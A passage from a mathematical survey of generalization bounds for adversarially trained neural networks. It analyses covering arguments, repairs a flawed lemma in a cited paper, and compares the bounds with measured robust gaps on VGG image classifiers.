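| Theorem 11, same length for each class vector | 12,650 | 176,000 |
| Theorem 11 with spectral norms of at most 2 | 12,650 | 17,600 |
| Weight cover at the best single resolution, using the range of the loss | 4.7 | 7.2 |

The bound in the last row increases by only about half, even though $M_l$ grows from 2 to 20, as in the first row. Its dependence on $K$ comes almost entirely from the weights in the last layer, and approaches $\sqrt K$ only when that layer contains most of the network's weights. Both of its values are still well above the ceiling of 0.5.

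## Can the adversarial bound match the best bound for ordinary training?

The adversarial bound can match one version of the best bound for ordinary training. Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound for ordinary training that doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Xiao and colleagues extended it to the adversarial loss in *Bridging the Gap* by limiting the weights in a stronger norm. Their proof contains an error, but a small change repairs it. The stronger norm is a more serious drawback, because it makes the new bound larger than the older bound from the weight cover when the network's weights are dense.

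### The bound for ordinary training

Let $s_j$ bound the spectral norm of layer $j$, and let $b_j$ bound its $(2,1)$-norm, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network within these limits has an error rate on new data no larger than the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus

$$\frac{72\,B\log(2h)\log n}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=1}^ls_j\;\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

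plus $8/n$ and the usual confidence term. Their main theorem lets each trained network use its own norms in place of limits fixed in advance. To get this, they apply the bound to a whole grid of possible limits and divide $\delta$ among them, which adds only logarithms.

The bound can also depend on the width $h$ through the norms. The ratio $b_j/s_j$ is 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero row and $h$ for the identity matrix of size $h$. Xiao and colleagues note in their 2026 article that the last factor in the bound therefore lies between $l^{3/2}$ and $l^{3/2}h$.

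*Bridging the Gap* describes this as the tightest bound for ordinary training, which is true for deep networks but not for every network. For the network with layer widths 784, 256, 256 and 1 and independent Gaussian weights, the last factor is about 420, before any logarithms. The bound of Golowich and colleagues instead multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by 3.0. That product is about 80 times the product of spectral norms here, so the corresponding factor is about 250. With ten square Gaussian layers of width 256, the last factor is about 4,000, and the factor for Golowich and colleagues is about 5 billion.

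### Averaging a few simple matrices

Maurey's sparsification lemma is the reason there is no parameter count. Suppose a vector $U$ equals $\sum_i\alpha_iV_i$, where the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to $\beta$, and every $V_i$ has length at most 1. If we draw $k$ of the $V_i$ at random, choosing $V_i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\beta$ each time, and multiply their average by $\beta$, the result equals $U$ in expectation. Its expected squared distance from $U$ is at most $\beta^2/k$. Some outcome must have a squared distance no larger than the expected one, so some scaled average of $k$ draws lies within $\beta/\sqrt k$ of $U$.

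For example, the vector $(0.6,-0.3,0.1)$ combines three signed unit vectors with coefficients that add up to 1. The average of two draws can be $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, which is 0.24 away, and the average of ten draws can equal the vector exactly.

There are at most $N^k$ possible averages of $k$ draws from $N$ vectors $V_i$, so the logarithm of the cover's size is at most $k\log N$. Here $k$ depends only on the accuracy and $\beta$, and the dimension enters only through $\log N$. For a matrix with a million entries whose absolute values sum to $\beta$, an accuracy of $\beta/10$ takes 100 draws from two million signed single-entry matrices, which gives a logarithm of about 1,450. The basic estimate for covering a ball in a million dimensions gives a logarithm of 3.4 million.

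Bartlett and colleagues apply the lemma to the product $WX$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs to a layer. Let $r_m$ be the length of row $m$ of $X$, which lists the values of coordinate $m$ across the sample, and let $E_{im}$ be the matrix with a single 1 in position $(i,m)$. Then

$$WX=\sum_{i,m}W_{im}\,r_m\cdot\frac{E_{im}X}{r_m},$$

and every matrix $E_{im}X/r_m$ has Frobenius norm 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients' absolute values add up to at most $b\|X\|_F$, where $b$ bounds the $(2,1)$-norm of $W$. An accuracy of $\delta$ thus takes about $b^2\|X\|_F^2/\delta^2$ draws.

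The last step is to divide the permitted error among the layers. If layer $j$ contributes a relative error $t_j$, the logarithm of its covering number is proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^2/t_j^2$. For a fixed total error, the sum of these logarithms is smallest when $t_j$ is proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$, and this choice produces the unusual exponents in the bound.

### Why this cover does not survive an attack

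Each draw of the pair $(i,m)$ adds $\pm b\|X\|_F/(kr_m)$ to one entry of the stand-in matrix. This step is large for coordinates that are small throughout the sample. Large steps do no harm in ordinary training, where those coordinates hardly affect the output, but an attacker can make those coordinates larger.

Suppose the sample is the single input $x=(1,\,0.001)$, with $b=1$ and $k=100$, so that the cover has resolution 0.1. The second entry of every stand-in is then a multiple of 10. The zero vector is an acceptable stand-in for the weight vector $w=(0,1)$, because their outputs at $x$ differ by only 0.001. But with label $+1$ and a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, the worst-case outputs are 0 for the zero vector and $-0.499$ for $w$, which differ by about five times the resolution.

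We could try to recompute the step sizes for the attacked inputs, but those inputs depend on the network, including the layers we have not covered yet.

### A cover that holds at all perturbed inputs

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues replace a layer's fixed inputs with a set $\mathcal X$ of possible inputs. A finite set $\mathcal C$ of allowed matrices is a $\delta$-uniform cover if, for every $X$ in $\mathcal X$, the products $\hat WX$ with $\hat W\in\mathcal C$ form a $\delta$-cover of the products $WX$ with $W$ in the class. The uniform covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For the first layer, $\mathcal X$ contains all perturbed versions of the sample. For each later layer, it contains everything the earlier layers can produce from these perturbed samples.

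To bound this number, they measure each matrix by $a_j$, a limit on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Now the simple matrices are just the signed $E_{im}$, with no rescaling by the data. For inputs with $\|X\|_F\le\beta$, Maurey's lemma gives a uniform cover whose size has logarithm at most

$$\Big\lceil\frac{a_j^2\beta^2}{\delta^2}\Big\rceil\log(2h^2).$$

Their Lemma 7 then combines the layers. It compares a network $f$ with its stand-in $\hat f$ at the intermediate adversarial examples and adds up the errors from layer to layer, as in ordinary training.

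The lemma is false as stated, because the definition fixes the inputs $X$ before the stand-in for $W$ is chosen. It guarantees an accurate stand-in for each $X$, but different inputs may need different stand-ins. The intermediate adversarial examples depend on $\hat f$ as well as $f$, so we know them only after choosing the stand-in, and the definition does not guarantee that this stand-in is accurate on them.

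A class of four one-layer networks shows the problem. Let the weight vectors be $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, let the loss equal the output, and let the attacker choose between the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The outputs are 0 or ½ at the first input and 0 or 1 at the second. At each input, the vectors $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ produce both values, so they form a uniform cover with no error. But the adversarial losses of the four networks are 0, ½, 1 and 1. Covering them at a resolution finer than ¼ takes three functions, whereas the bound in Lemma 7 is two.

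The main theorem survives, because Maurey's lemma can do more than the paper asks of it. Apply it to the matrix $W$ itself, with distances in the Frobenius norm, instead of to the product $WX$. The signed matrices $E_{im}$ have Frobenius norm 1, so some average $\hat W$ of $k$ draws satisfies $\|W-\hat W\|_F\le a_j/\sqrt k$. For every vector $v$ we then have

$$\|Wv-\hat Wv\|_2\le\frac{a_j}{\sqrt k}\,\|v\|_2.$$

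We choose this stand-in without looking at any input, and it is accurate at all of them. The number of draws is the same as before. (Some averages may exceed the limit $s_j$ on the spectral norm. Replacing each of these by a nearby allowed matrix at most doubles the error.)

The repaired cover is a cover of the weights that uses sparse averages instead of a grid, although *Bridging the Gap* states that Maurey's lemma cannot bound a cover of the weights. Sparse averages and grids approximate the weights in the same norm, so we can also use whichever gives the smaller cover for each layer and resolution.

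Let $\bar B$ be the greatest Euclidean length of a perturbed input. Apart from constants and rounding, the layer-swapping argument behind the weight cover now gives

$$\log\mathcal N(\tilde{\mathcal H},\zeta)\lesssim\frac{L_\phi^2\bar B^2\log(2h^2)}{\zeta^2}\prod_{j=1}^ls_j^2\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

(The paper's Theorem 8 omits the squares on the product and the sum.) Dudley's integral then bounds the robust generalization gap, up to logarithms in $h$ and $n$ and the confidence term, by

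$$\frac{L_\phi\,\bar B}{\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=1}^ls_j\;\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

which is Theorem 1 of *Bridging the Gap*. For the margin loss, a constant times $1/\gamma$ replaces $L_\phi$.

Bartlett and colleagues also allow a reference matrix for each layer, such as the identity in a residual network, and measure only how far the weights are from it. The repaired proof also allows reference matrices, since we can apply Maurey's lemma to the difference between each layer's weights and its reference matrix.

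### What the stronger norm costs

Replacing $\bar B$ with $B$ in Theorem 1 gives the bound in the first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues, which also used the sum of absolute values. Their final version replaced this sum with the $(2,1)$-norm, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for a matrix with $d$ columns. *Bridging the Gap* calls the distinction minor because "the two norms are close". They are close when each row has only a few large entries, but for a row of $d$ independent Gaussian weights, the sum of absolute values is about $0.8\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length.

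A cover that has to work for every input cannot simply go back to the smaller norm. Even for a single row, approximating all weight vectors of Euclidean length at most 1 on every input of length 1 requires covering a ball in $d$ dimensions, so the logarithm of the cover's size is proportional to $d$. Ordinary training avoids this linear dependence because the cover only has to be accurate on a fixed sample, whereas the adversarial bound avoids it by limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values.

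For the three-layer Gaussian network, the last factor rises from 420 in the ordinary bound to about 7,400 in the new one. The weight cover with a grid has $\sqrt k$ in the same place, where $k$ is the number of weights, which is only about 520. For ten square Gaussian layers of width 256, the factor is roughly 4,000 for ordinary training, 52,000 for the new bound and 810 for the grid. Ignoring logarithms, the 2022 method with spectral norms had therefore already matched the ordinary bound for dense networks like these, and improved on it for the deeper one.

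Sparse averages help when most of a layer's total magnitude is in a few entries. A 256-by-256 layer with sixteen ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has $a_j/s_j=16$, while the square root of its number of entries is 256. For the full identity matrix, both are 256.

When the loss is bounded, the grid also keeps its advantage over the perturbation cover. Using the grid can put the product of norms inside a logarithm, whereas sparse averages leave it as a multiplicative factor in the bound.

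Xiao and colleagues also call their bound "strictly tighter" than that of Mustafa and colleagues. They argue that the sum of absolute values is at most $\sqrt d$ times the $(2,1)$-norm, while the perturbation cover already adds a factor of at least $\sqrt d$. But the $d$ in the norm inequality is the number of columns of a layer, which equals the input dimension only for the first layer. If a hidden layer is much wider than the input, the bound of Mustafa and colleagues can be tighter. It can also be tighter for rotations and shears, where the perturbation cover involves four parameters instead of $d$.

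### The dimension factor for $\ell_\infty$ attacks

The bound still depends on the dimension through $\bar B$, which can reach $B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The same term appears in the weight cover, where it added about 6% on CIFAR-10.

*Bridging the Gap* calls $\bar B$ unavoidable, citing the two-sided bound for linear classifiers due to Awasthi and colleagues. If $W$ limits the $r$-norm of the weights, the attack adds at most

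$$\frac{\varepsilon W\max\{1,d^{\,1-1/p-1/r}\}}{2\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity, and the adversarial complexity is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this amount. With Euclidean weights and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the factor is $\sqrt d$, and no proof can remove it. With a limit on the sum of absolute values, $r=1$ and the factor is 1. Theorem 1 limits that sum as well, yet for a single layer its attack term is of order $a_1\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. In that case the $\sqrt d$ comes from the proof.

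The paper concludes from the matching bounds that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical". Two upper bounds of the same form do not establish this, because either could be far above the quantity it bounds.

### Later work

Xiao and colleagues do not cite *Bridging the Gap* in their 2026 journal article. They attribute the difference between their bound and the one for ordinary training to needing two separate ways of working through the layers.

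*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, which appeared two months after *Bridging the Gap*, gives a bound for networks that still has a term of order $l\,d\,\sqrt{\sum_ja_j^2/s_j^2}$. The paper calls such terms relatively small, although $d$ is 784 even for MNIST. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) constructs a cover of the weights of networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. Its adversarial complexity contains no maximum over perturbations, so the result is not a direct bound in the sense used here.

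*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the most precise recent result, which concerns parameter counting. It covers networks whose weights and biases all lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, measuring the distance between two networks by the largest difference between their outputs at any input in a bounded region. Such a cover also covers the adversarial loss class. The results also apply to convolutional and residual networks, and they allow bias terms, which the earlier direct bounds exclude.

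Deng and colleagues use two symmetries to get a smaller cover. Rescaling a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights against each other can leave the network's function unchanged, so each hidden neuron has one redundant parameter. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, which divides the size of the cover by $h_j!$ for each hidden layer $j$ with $h_j$ neurons. With $S$ parameters and $H$ hidden neurons, the covering number at resolution $\zeta$ is at most a constant times $\zeta^{-(S-H)}$, compared with $\zeta^{-S}$ when the redundant parameters are counted. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent.

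In a wide network the saving is small. With biases, the three-layer example has 267,009 parameters and 512 hidden neurons, so the exponent falls by 0.2%, to 266,497, which is the number of weights plus one. Suppose all parameters are at most 1 in size, pixels lie between 0 and 1, and the loss has range 1 and Lipschitz constant 1. With 60,000 examples, the best single resolution then gives an upper bound of nearly 8 on the complexity, which can never exceed 0.5 for a loss with this range.

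The matching lower bound shows that no cover of this kind can have a smaller exponent. The adversarial loss class may still be smaller, because the cover also separates networks whose adversarial losses agree on the sample.

### The direct bounds side by side

The table omits constants, logarithms, the loss's Lipschitz constant and the common factor $1/\sqrt n$. The last column gives the further factor for the three-layer Gaussian network. The first row is for ordinary training.

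| Bound | Networks | In front | Further factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, no attacker | any depth | $B\prod s_j$ | $\big(\sum(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ | 420 |
| Awasthi and colleagues, two covers | one hidden layer | $\Lambda W\bar B$ | $\sqrt{dh_1}$ | – |
| Awasthi and colleagues, sign patterns (proof incomplete) | one hidden ReLU layer | $\Lambda W\bar B$ | $C^*_S\sqrt{\Pi^*_S}$ | – |
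| Mustafa and colleagues, additive attack | any depth | $\bar B\prod s_j$ | $l\sqrt{d\sum b_j^2/s_j^2}$ | 17,400 |
| Xiao and colleagues, grid of weights, with spectral norms | any depth | $\bar B\prod s_j$ | $\sqrt k$ | 520 |
| Xiao and colleagues, *Bridging the Gap* | any depth | $\bar B\prod s_j$ | $\big(\sum(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ | 7,400 |
| Deng and colleagues | any depth, with biases | range of the loss | $\sqrt{S-H}$ | 520 |

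The published form of the grid bound uses Frobenius norms instead of the $s_j$, which makes it about 80 times larger in this example. The bound in every row depends on the number of classes through the last layer's norms or its number of weights.

### What cannot be improved

Theorem 9 of the 2026 article by Xiao and colleagues is a lower bound. For some activation function and some sample, the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of worst-case outputs $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'\in U(x)}yf(x')$ satisfies

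$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge c\,\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}$$

for a universal constant $c$. The proof takes the identity as the activation function. The first layer has one nonzero row $w$, and each later layer multiplies the result by $M_j$. The network is then a linear classifier whose weight vector can have any length up to $M=\prod_jM_j$, and the lower bound for linear classifiers under attack finishes the argument.

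ReLU networks need a separate argument, and a short one is enough. Keep the same weights, use a Euclidean attack, and let all $n$ examples be the same input $x_0$ of length $B$ with label $-1$. If $w$ points along $x_0$ and has length $M_1$, the attacker's best move is to lengthen $x_0$ by $\varepsilon$. Every number passing through the network is positive, so ReLU has no effect, and the worst-case output is $-M(B+\varepsilon)$ on every example. If $w=0$, it is 0. The supremum over the class is at least the better of these two choices, so

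$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge M(B+\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_\sigma\max\Big\{0,-\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\Big\}=\frac{M(B+\varepsilon)}{2n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big|\sum_i\sigma_i\Big|\ge\frac{M(B+\varepsilon)}{2\sqrt{2n}}.$$

The last step applies Khintchine's inequality. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, choosing $x_0$ with equal entries replaces $B+\varepsilon$ with $B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. With Frobenius and spectral norms, the dimension factor in $\bar B$ is therefore unavoidable for ReLU networks too.

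In a construction by Bartlett and colleagues, two ReLU neurons per layer carry the positive and negative parts of $w\cdot x$ separately, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The network then equals a linear function at every input, perturbed or not, so the lower bounds for linear classifiers apply to any sample, not just a specially chosen one. The construction weakens these bounds by a factor of 2 at any depth with spectral norms, and by $2^{l/2}$ with Frobenius norms, which is 32 for ten layers.

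These lower bounds apply to the networks' outputs, so they do not conflict with the bounds for a loss between 0 and 1 that have the product of norms inside a logarithm.

For the three-layer example with every $M_j=2$, $B=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 60,000 examples, the lower bound is 0.12. The published weight-cover bound is 6,300, about 52,000 times larger. The argument without a cover gives an upper bound of 3.0, so the true value at this sample size lies between 0.12 and 3.0. But that upper bound does not tend to zero as the sample grows.

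For the adversarial bounds that do tend to zero, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows with width, which it does not in ordinary training. With Frobenius norms and no attacker, the bound of Golowich and colleagues exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt l$, whatever the width. Under attack, the gap for the weight-cover bound is a factor of order $h\sqrt{l\log l}$. The constructions behind the lower bounds use only one or two active neurons per layer, so they don't show whether wider networks need more data under attack.

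## How large are the bounds for real networks, and what do they explain?

For trained image classifiers, the published bounds exceed the largest possible generalization gap by many orders of magnitude. Using the fact that the loss never exceeds 1 removes most of the excess, but the resulting bound is still far too large to be informative. The published bounds grow in proportion to the product of the layers' norms, while the smaller bound barely depends on it. This makes it hard to use either to explain why robust generalization is poor.

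### Measured gaps

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, which are convolutional image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon=8/255$. They approximated the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and moves back into the perturbation set if the step leaves it. The attack took 20 steps per image during training and 40 during testing.

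The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

As with any attack algorithm, the errors on attacked images are only lower estimates.

Across the VGG networks, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms was consistently larger after adversarial training than after standard training, and the margins were somewhat smaller.

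Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced both the norm product and the robust gap. But stronger weight decay also raised the training error. At 0.009, VGG-16 misclassified 90% of both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore came from fitting the training data less well. The smallest norm product that Xiao and colleagues reached with weight decay, $6.01\times10^{12}$, was still about three times the value after standard training.

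### Applying a bound to one trained network

The theorems require us to choose the norm limits $M_j$ and the margin $\gamma$ before seeing the sample. Xiao and colleagues set $M_j$ to the norm of the trained layer and $\gamma$ to the 5th percentile of the margins on the attacked training images. Both depend on the sample, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply. Bartlett and colleagues solve this problem for ordinary training by using a grid of norm levels and dividing $\delta$ among them. The same method works here and adds little to the bound.

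For ReLU networks without bias terms, one number is enough to describe the level. Rescaling the layers against each other leaves the function unchanged, so we can give all of them the same Frobenius norm without changing the product. Dividing the last layer by $\gamma$ turns a margin of $\gamma$ into a margin of 1. Only the ratio

$$T=\frac1\gamma\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_F$$

then matters.

We apply the theorem with margin 1 at each of the 81 levels $T=1,2,4,\dots,2^{80}$, with $\delta/81$ in place of $\delta$. The trained network belongs to the smallest level at or above its ratio. Rounding up to that level at most doubles the complexity bound. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, using $\delta/81$ raises the confidence term from 0.022 to 0.030.

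Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use a similar argument. They rescale all layers to a common spectral norm and combine the bounds for a grid of values of that norm.

On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report bounds above $10^9$ for the VGG networks, and most of this comes from the norms. The other factors increase the bound further. Consider a nineteen-layer network with 20 million weights, about the size of VGG-19 for these images, and a ratio $T$ of $10^{14}$, which is within the range they plot. With perturbed inputs of Euclidean length at most 31.7, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the weight cover for many classes gives

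$$\frac{48\times31.7}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\times\sqrt{2\times10^7\times\log57}\times10^{14}\approx6\times10^{18}.$$

This treats each norm as a limit on how far its layer can stretch a vector. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. A bound above 1 is called vacuous because it holds for any network and any data.

### Can a ratio of bounds explain a ratio of gaps?

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are far too large in practice, but still use them to explain the differences between the gaps. They write each bound as a constant times $T$, with

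$$C_{\mathrm{std}}=\frac{B\sqrt l}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}}{\sqrt n},$$

and treat the gaps as proportional to these products. On this reading, the robust gap of the adversarially trained network exceeds its clean gap because $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is larger than $C_{\mathrm{std}}$. Its clean gap exceeds that of the standard network because adversarial training increases $T$.

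An upper bound need not be proportional to the quantity it bounds, and the table from Xiao and colleagues includes a case where it is not. For the standard network, the adversarial bound is larger than the standard bound, but the robust gap is 0% and the clean gap is 10.45%. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate because the network misclassifies every attacked training image, but it is still consistent with the bounds.

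The comparison of the constants has a further problem. If we set $\varepsilon=0$, the adversarial and ordinary losses are identical, and so are the two gaps. The constants should then agree as well, but their ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{adv}}}{C_{\mathrm{std}}}=h\sqrt{\log l}.$$

For VGG-19, the ratio of the adversarial constant to the standard one is at least 5,270, because $h$ counts the input dimension of 3,072. The ratio comes entirely from the difference between the two proofs. The standard constant comes from the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues and the adversarial constant comes from a grid over the weights, so the ratio can't measure how robustness affects generalization.

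Using the weight cover for both losses would leave only the change in input length. For these images that is a factor of about 1.06, while the measured gap grows by a factor of 2.2, from 26.34% to 58.90%. ($C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ also omits the factor of $\sqrt d$ that the published theorem has for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.)

Three of the four authors had reached the opposite conclusion in the 2023 PAC-Bayesian paper. They attributed the extra factors in earlier adversarial bounds to the mathematics and argued that these factors do not contribute to poor robust generalization.

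The argument about norms is better, because it compares two networks using the same formula. We can test it further with measurements from the 2023 paper, which applies nearly the same formula to VGG networks after standard and adversarial training. The only explicit difference is that the adversarial bound has $B+\varepsilon$ where the standard bound has $B$.

| Data | Clean gap, standard training | Robust gap, adversarial training | Increase in the gap | Increase in the bound |
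|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 9.67% | 8.6 times | 2.4 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 51.41% | 5.6 times | 45 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 78.82% | 3.3 times | 49 times |

The gap grows most on MNIST and least on CIFAR-100, while the bound does the opposite, so the gap is far from proportional to the bound. The bound is better at ranking the gaps. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six measurements, the one with the larger bound also has the larger gap. But much of this agreement only reflects that CIFAR-100 is harder than MNIST.

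Other experiments support the idea that the weights chosen by training matter. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.2. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images, averaged over three runs. Without an attacker, the method made little difference.

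Both methods used the same architecture, attack and number of examples, so the difference must come from the solutions they found. It is less clear which norm describes that difference. For convolutional networks, however, Tsilivis and colleagues found that gradient descent generalized better. In their analysis of linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the better norm to limit also depends on the data. Their bounds imply that limiting the $\ell_1$ norm is better when the correct weights are sparse and the inputs are dense, and that limiting the $\ell_2$ norm is better when the weights are dense and the inputs are sparse.

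Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, offer a rival explanation based on the distribution of perturbed examples that adversarial training produces, rather than on norms. They report that overfitting under attack occurs alongside increasing difficulty in generalizing on those examples. Adversarial training changes the weights and the perturbed data together, so a correlation between norms and generalization gaps doesn't establish which of the two is responsible.

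### Using the range of the loss

Some bounds in the earlier table for the three-layer example stop Dudley's integral at the range of the loss, which moves the product of norms inside a logarithm. The derivation below, which is not in the article by Xiao and colleagues, gives a formula for such a bound.

Take a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and an $\ell_2$ attack. With $k$ weights, norm product $M$ and $\bar B=B+\varepsilon$, the weight cover gives

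$$\log\mathcal N(\tilde{\mathcal H},\zeta)\le k\log\frac{3lM\bar B}{\zeta}.$$

The functions in the class have size at most 1, so Dudley's integral ends at $\tfrac12$, however large $M$ is. Taking $\alpha=0$ and substituting $\zeta=t/2$, we get

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{k\log\frac{3lM\bar B}{\zeta}}\,d\zeta=\frac{6\sqrt k}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log\frac{6lM\bar B}{t}}\,dt.$$

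The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the proof of Theorem 7 bounds the last integral by $\sqrt{\log(6lM\bar B)+1}$. Therefore

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le6\sqrt{\frac{k\,\big(\log(6lM\bar B)+1\big)}{n}}.$$

In the three-layer example, $6lM\bar B=6\times3\times8\times10.5=1{,}512$, and the bound is about 36 instead of 6,300. Subtracting $\tfrac12$ from every loss halves the size of the functions and reduces the bound to 19, the value in the earlier table.

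Even 36 is far above the ceiling of 0.5, and getting below it would take about 1,200 training examples per weight.

With the norms and the Lipschitz constant of the margin loss both inside the logarithm, the bound for the VGG-sized network falls from $6\times10^{18}$ to about 780. If adversarial training made the norm product a hundred times larger, the published bound would grow a hundredfold, but the new one would grow by only 5%.

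Both bounds hold for the same networks. If gaps were proportional to bounds, the first would imply that the hundredfold increase explains a very large part of the gap, and the second that it hardly matters. Norms may still influence the gap, but showing this requires experiments that change the norms while keeping other things fixed.

### Can any uniform bound explain generalization?

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) question whether uniform bounds, which hold for every network in a class, can explain the behaviour of the particular networks that gradient descent finds. They study ordinary training, with no attacker.

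Their first objection is empirical. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Over the range of sample sizes $n$ they tried, test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the bounds they evaluated, including Bartlett and colleagues' bound, grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce test error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8.

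The $1/\sqrt n$ rate in those bounds holds only for fixed norms. If the norms of adversarially trained networks grew this quickly, the published weight-cover bound would have the same problem. Such growth would have little effect on the bound with the norms inside a logarithm, which decreases with $n$ as long as the norms grow at most polynomially in $n$. But that bound is still enormous because it grows with the number of weights.

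The second objection is a theorem about a linear classifier trained on $n$ examples. Each input consists of a signal and a noise vector $z$. The signal is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise has many more than $n$ coordinates, and its squared length is close to 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step with learning rate 1 gives weights $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ on the noise.

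On a new example, the signal contributes $4n\|u\|_2^2=4$ to $yf(x)$ and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the example's own noise adds about 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels, the total becomes about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

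The reversed sample is as probable as the original one, so a uniform bound must also hold for the classifier trained on the original sample when its loss is averaged over the reversed one. That average is 1, while the expected loss is near 0, so the bound must be close to 1. Restricting the class to the classifiers that training produces does not help. Discarding a small fraction of the samples does not help either, because we would have to discard the same samples for every classifier.

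Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network generalized well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The objection also applies to the adversarial loss. The weight vector in the linear example has length about $6\sqrt n$, so a Euclidean attack of radius $\varepsilon$ lowers $yf(x)$ by about $6\varepsilon\sqrt n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the reduction is only 0.6, so new examples still have a margin of 3.4. The robust gap is therefore close to zero, but the uniform bound still has to be close to 1.

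For $\varepsilon=0.03$, the reduction is 18. Training examples still have a margin of 18, but new examples have a margin of $4-18=-14$. The classifier therefore makes no errors on attacked training data and errs on almost all attacked test data. The true gap is about 1, so a bound of 1 is tight.

Nagarajan and Kolter ask why networks generalize well when the bounds permit a large gap. Under adversarial training, VGG-19 has a gap of 58.90%, so the question is instead why the gap is so large. Any valid upper bound for that network must be at least 0.589, and even a perfectly tight one would not answer this question. An answer would need a lower bound for the networks that training produces, but the known lower bounds are for the adversarial class as a whole.

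### Replies to the objection

Nagarajan and Kolter limit their conclusion to two-sided bounds, which control how far the average loss can lie above or below the expected loss. Bounding the robust generalization gap requires only one direction, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also do not rule out that uniform bounds work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the caveat about regularization.

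The second limitation matters here because Xiao and colleagues used weight decay for most of their VGG networks, so the impossibility result does not directly cover those networks. A better uniform bound may still be possible for them, but even with weight decay, their norm products were far too large to give a useful bound.

The growth of the bounds with $n$ also depends on the batch size used in training. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds grow less with larger batches.

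*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that a particular algorithm can do well on a particular distribution even when uniform convergence cannot explain its success. The classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification does not rule this out, because learnability concerns what is possible across all data distributions.

### Do PAC-Bayesian bounds give better numbers?

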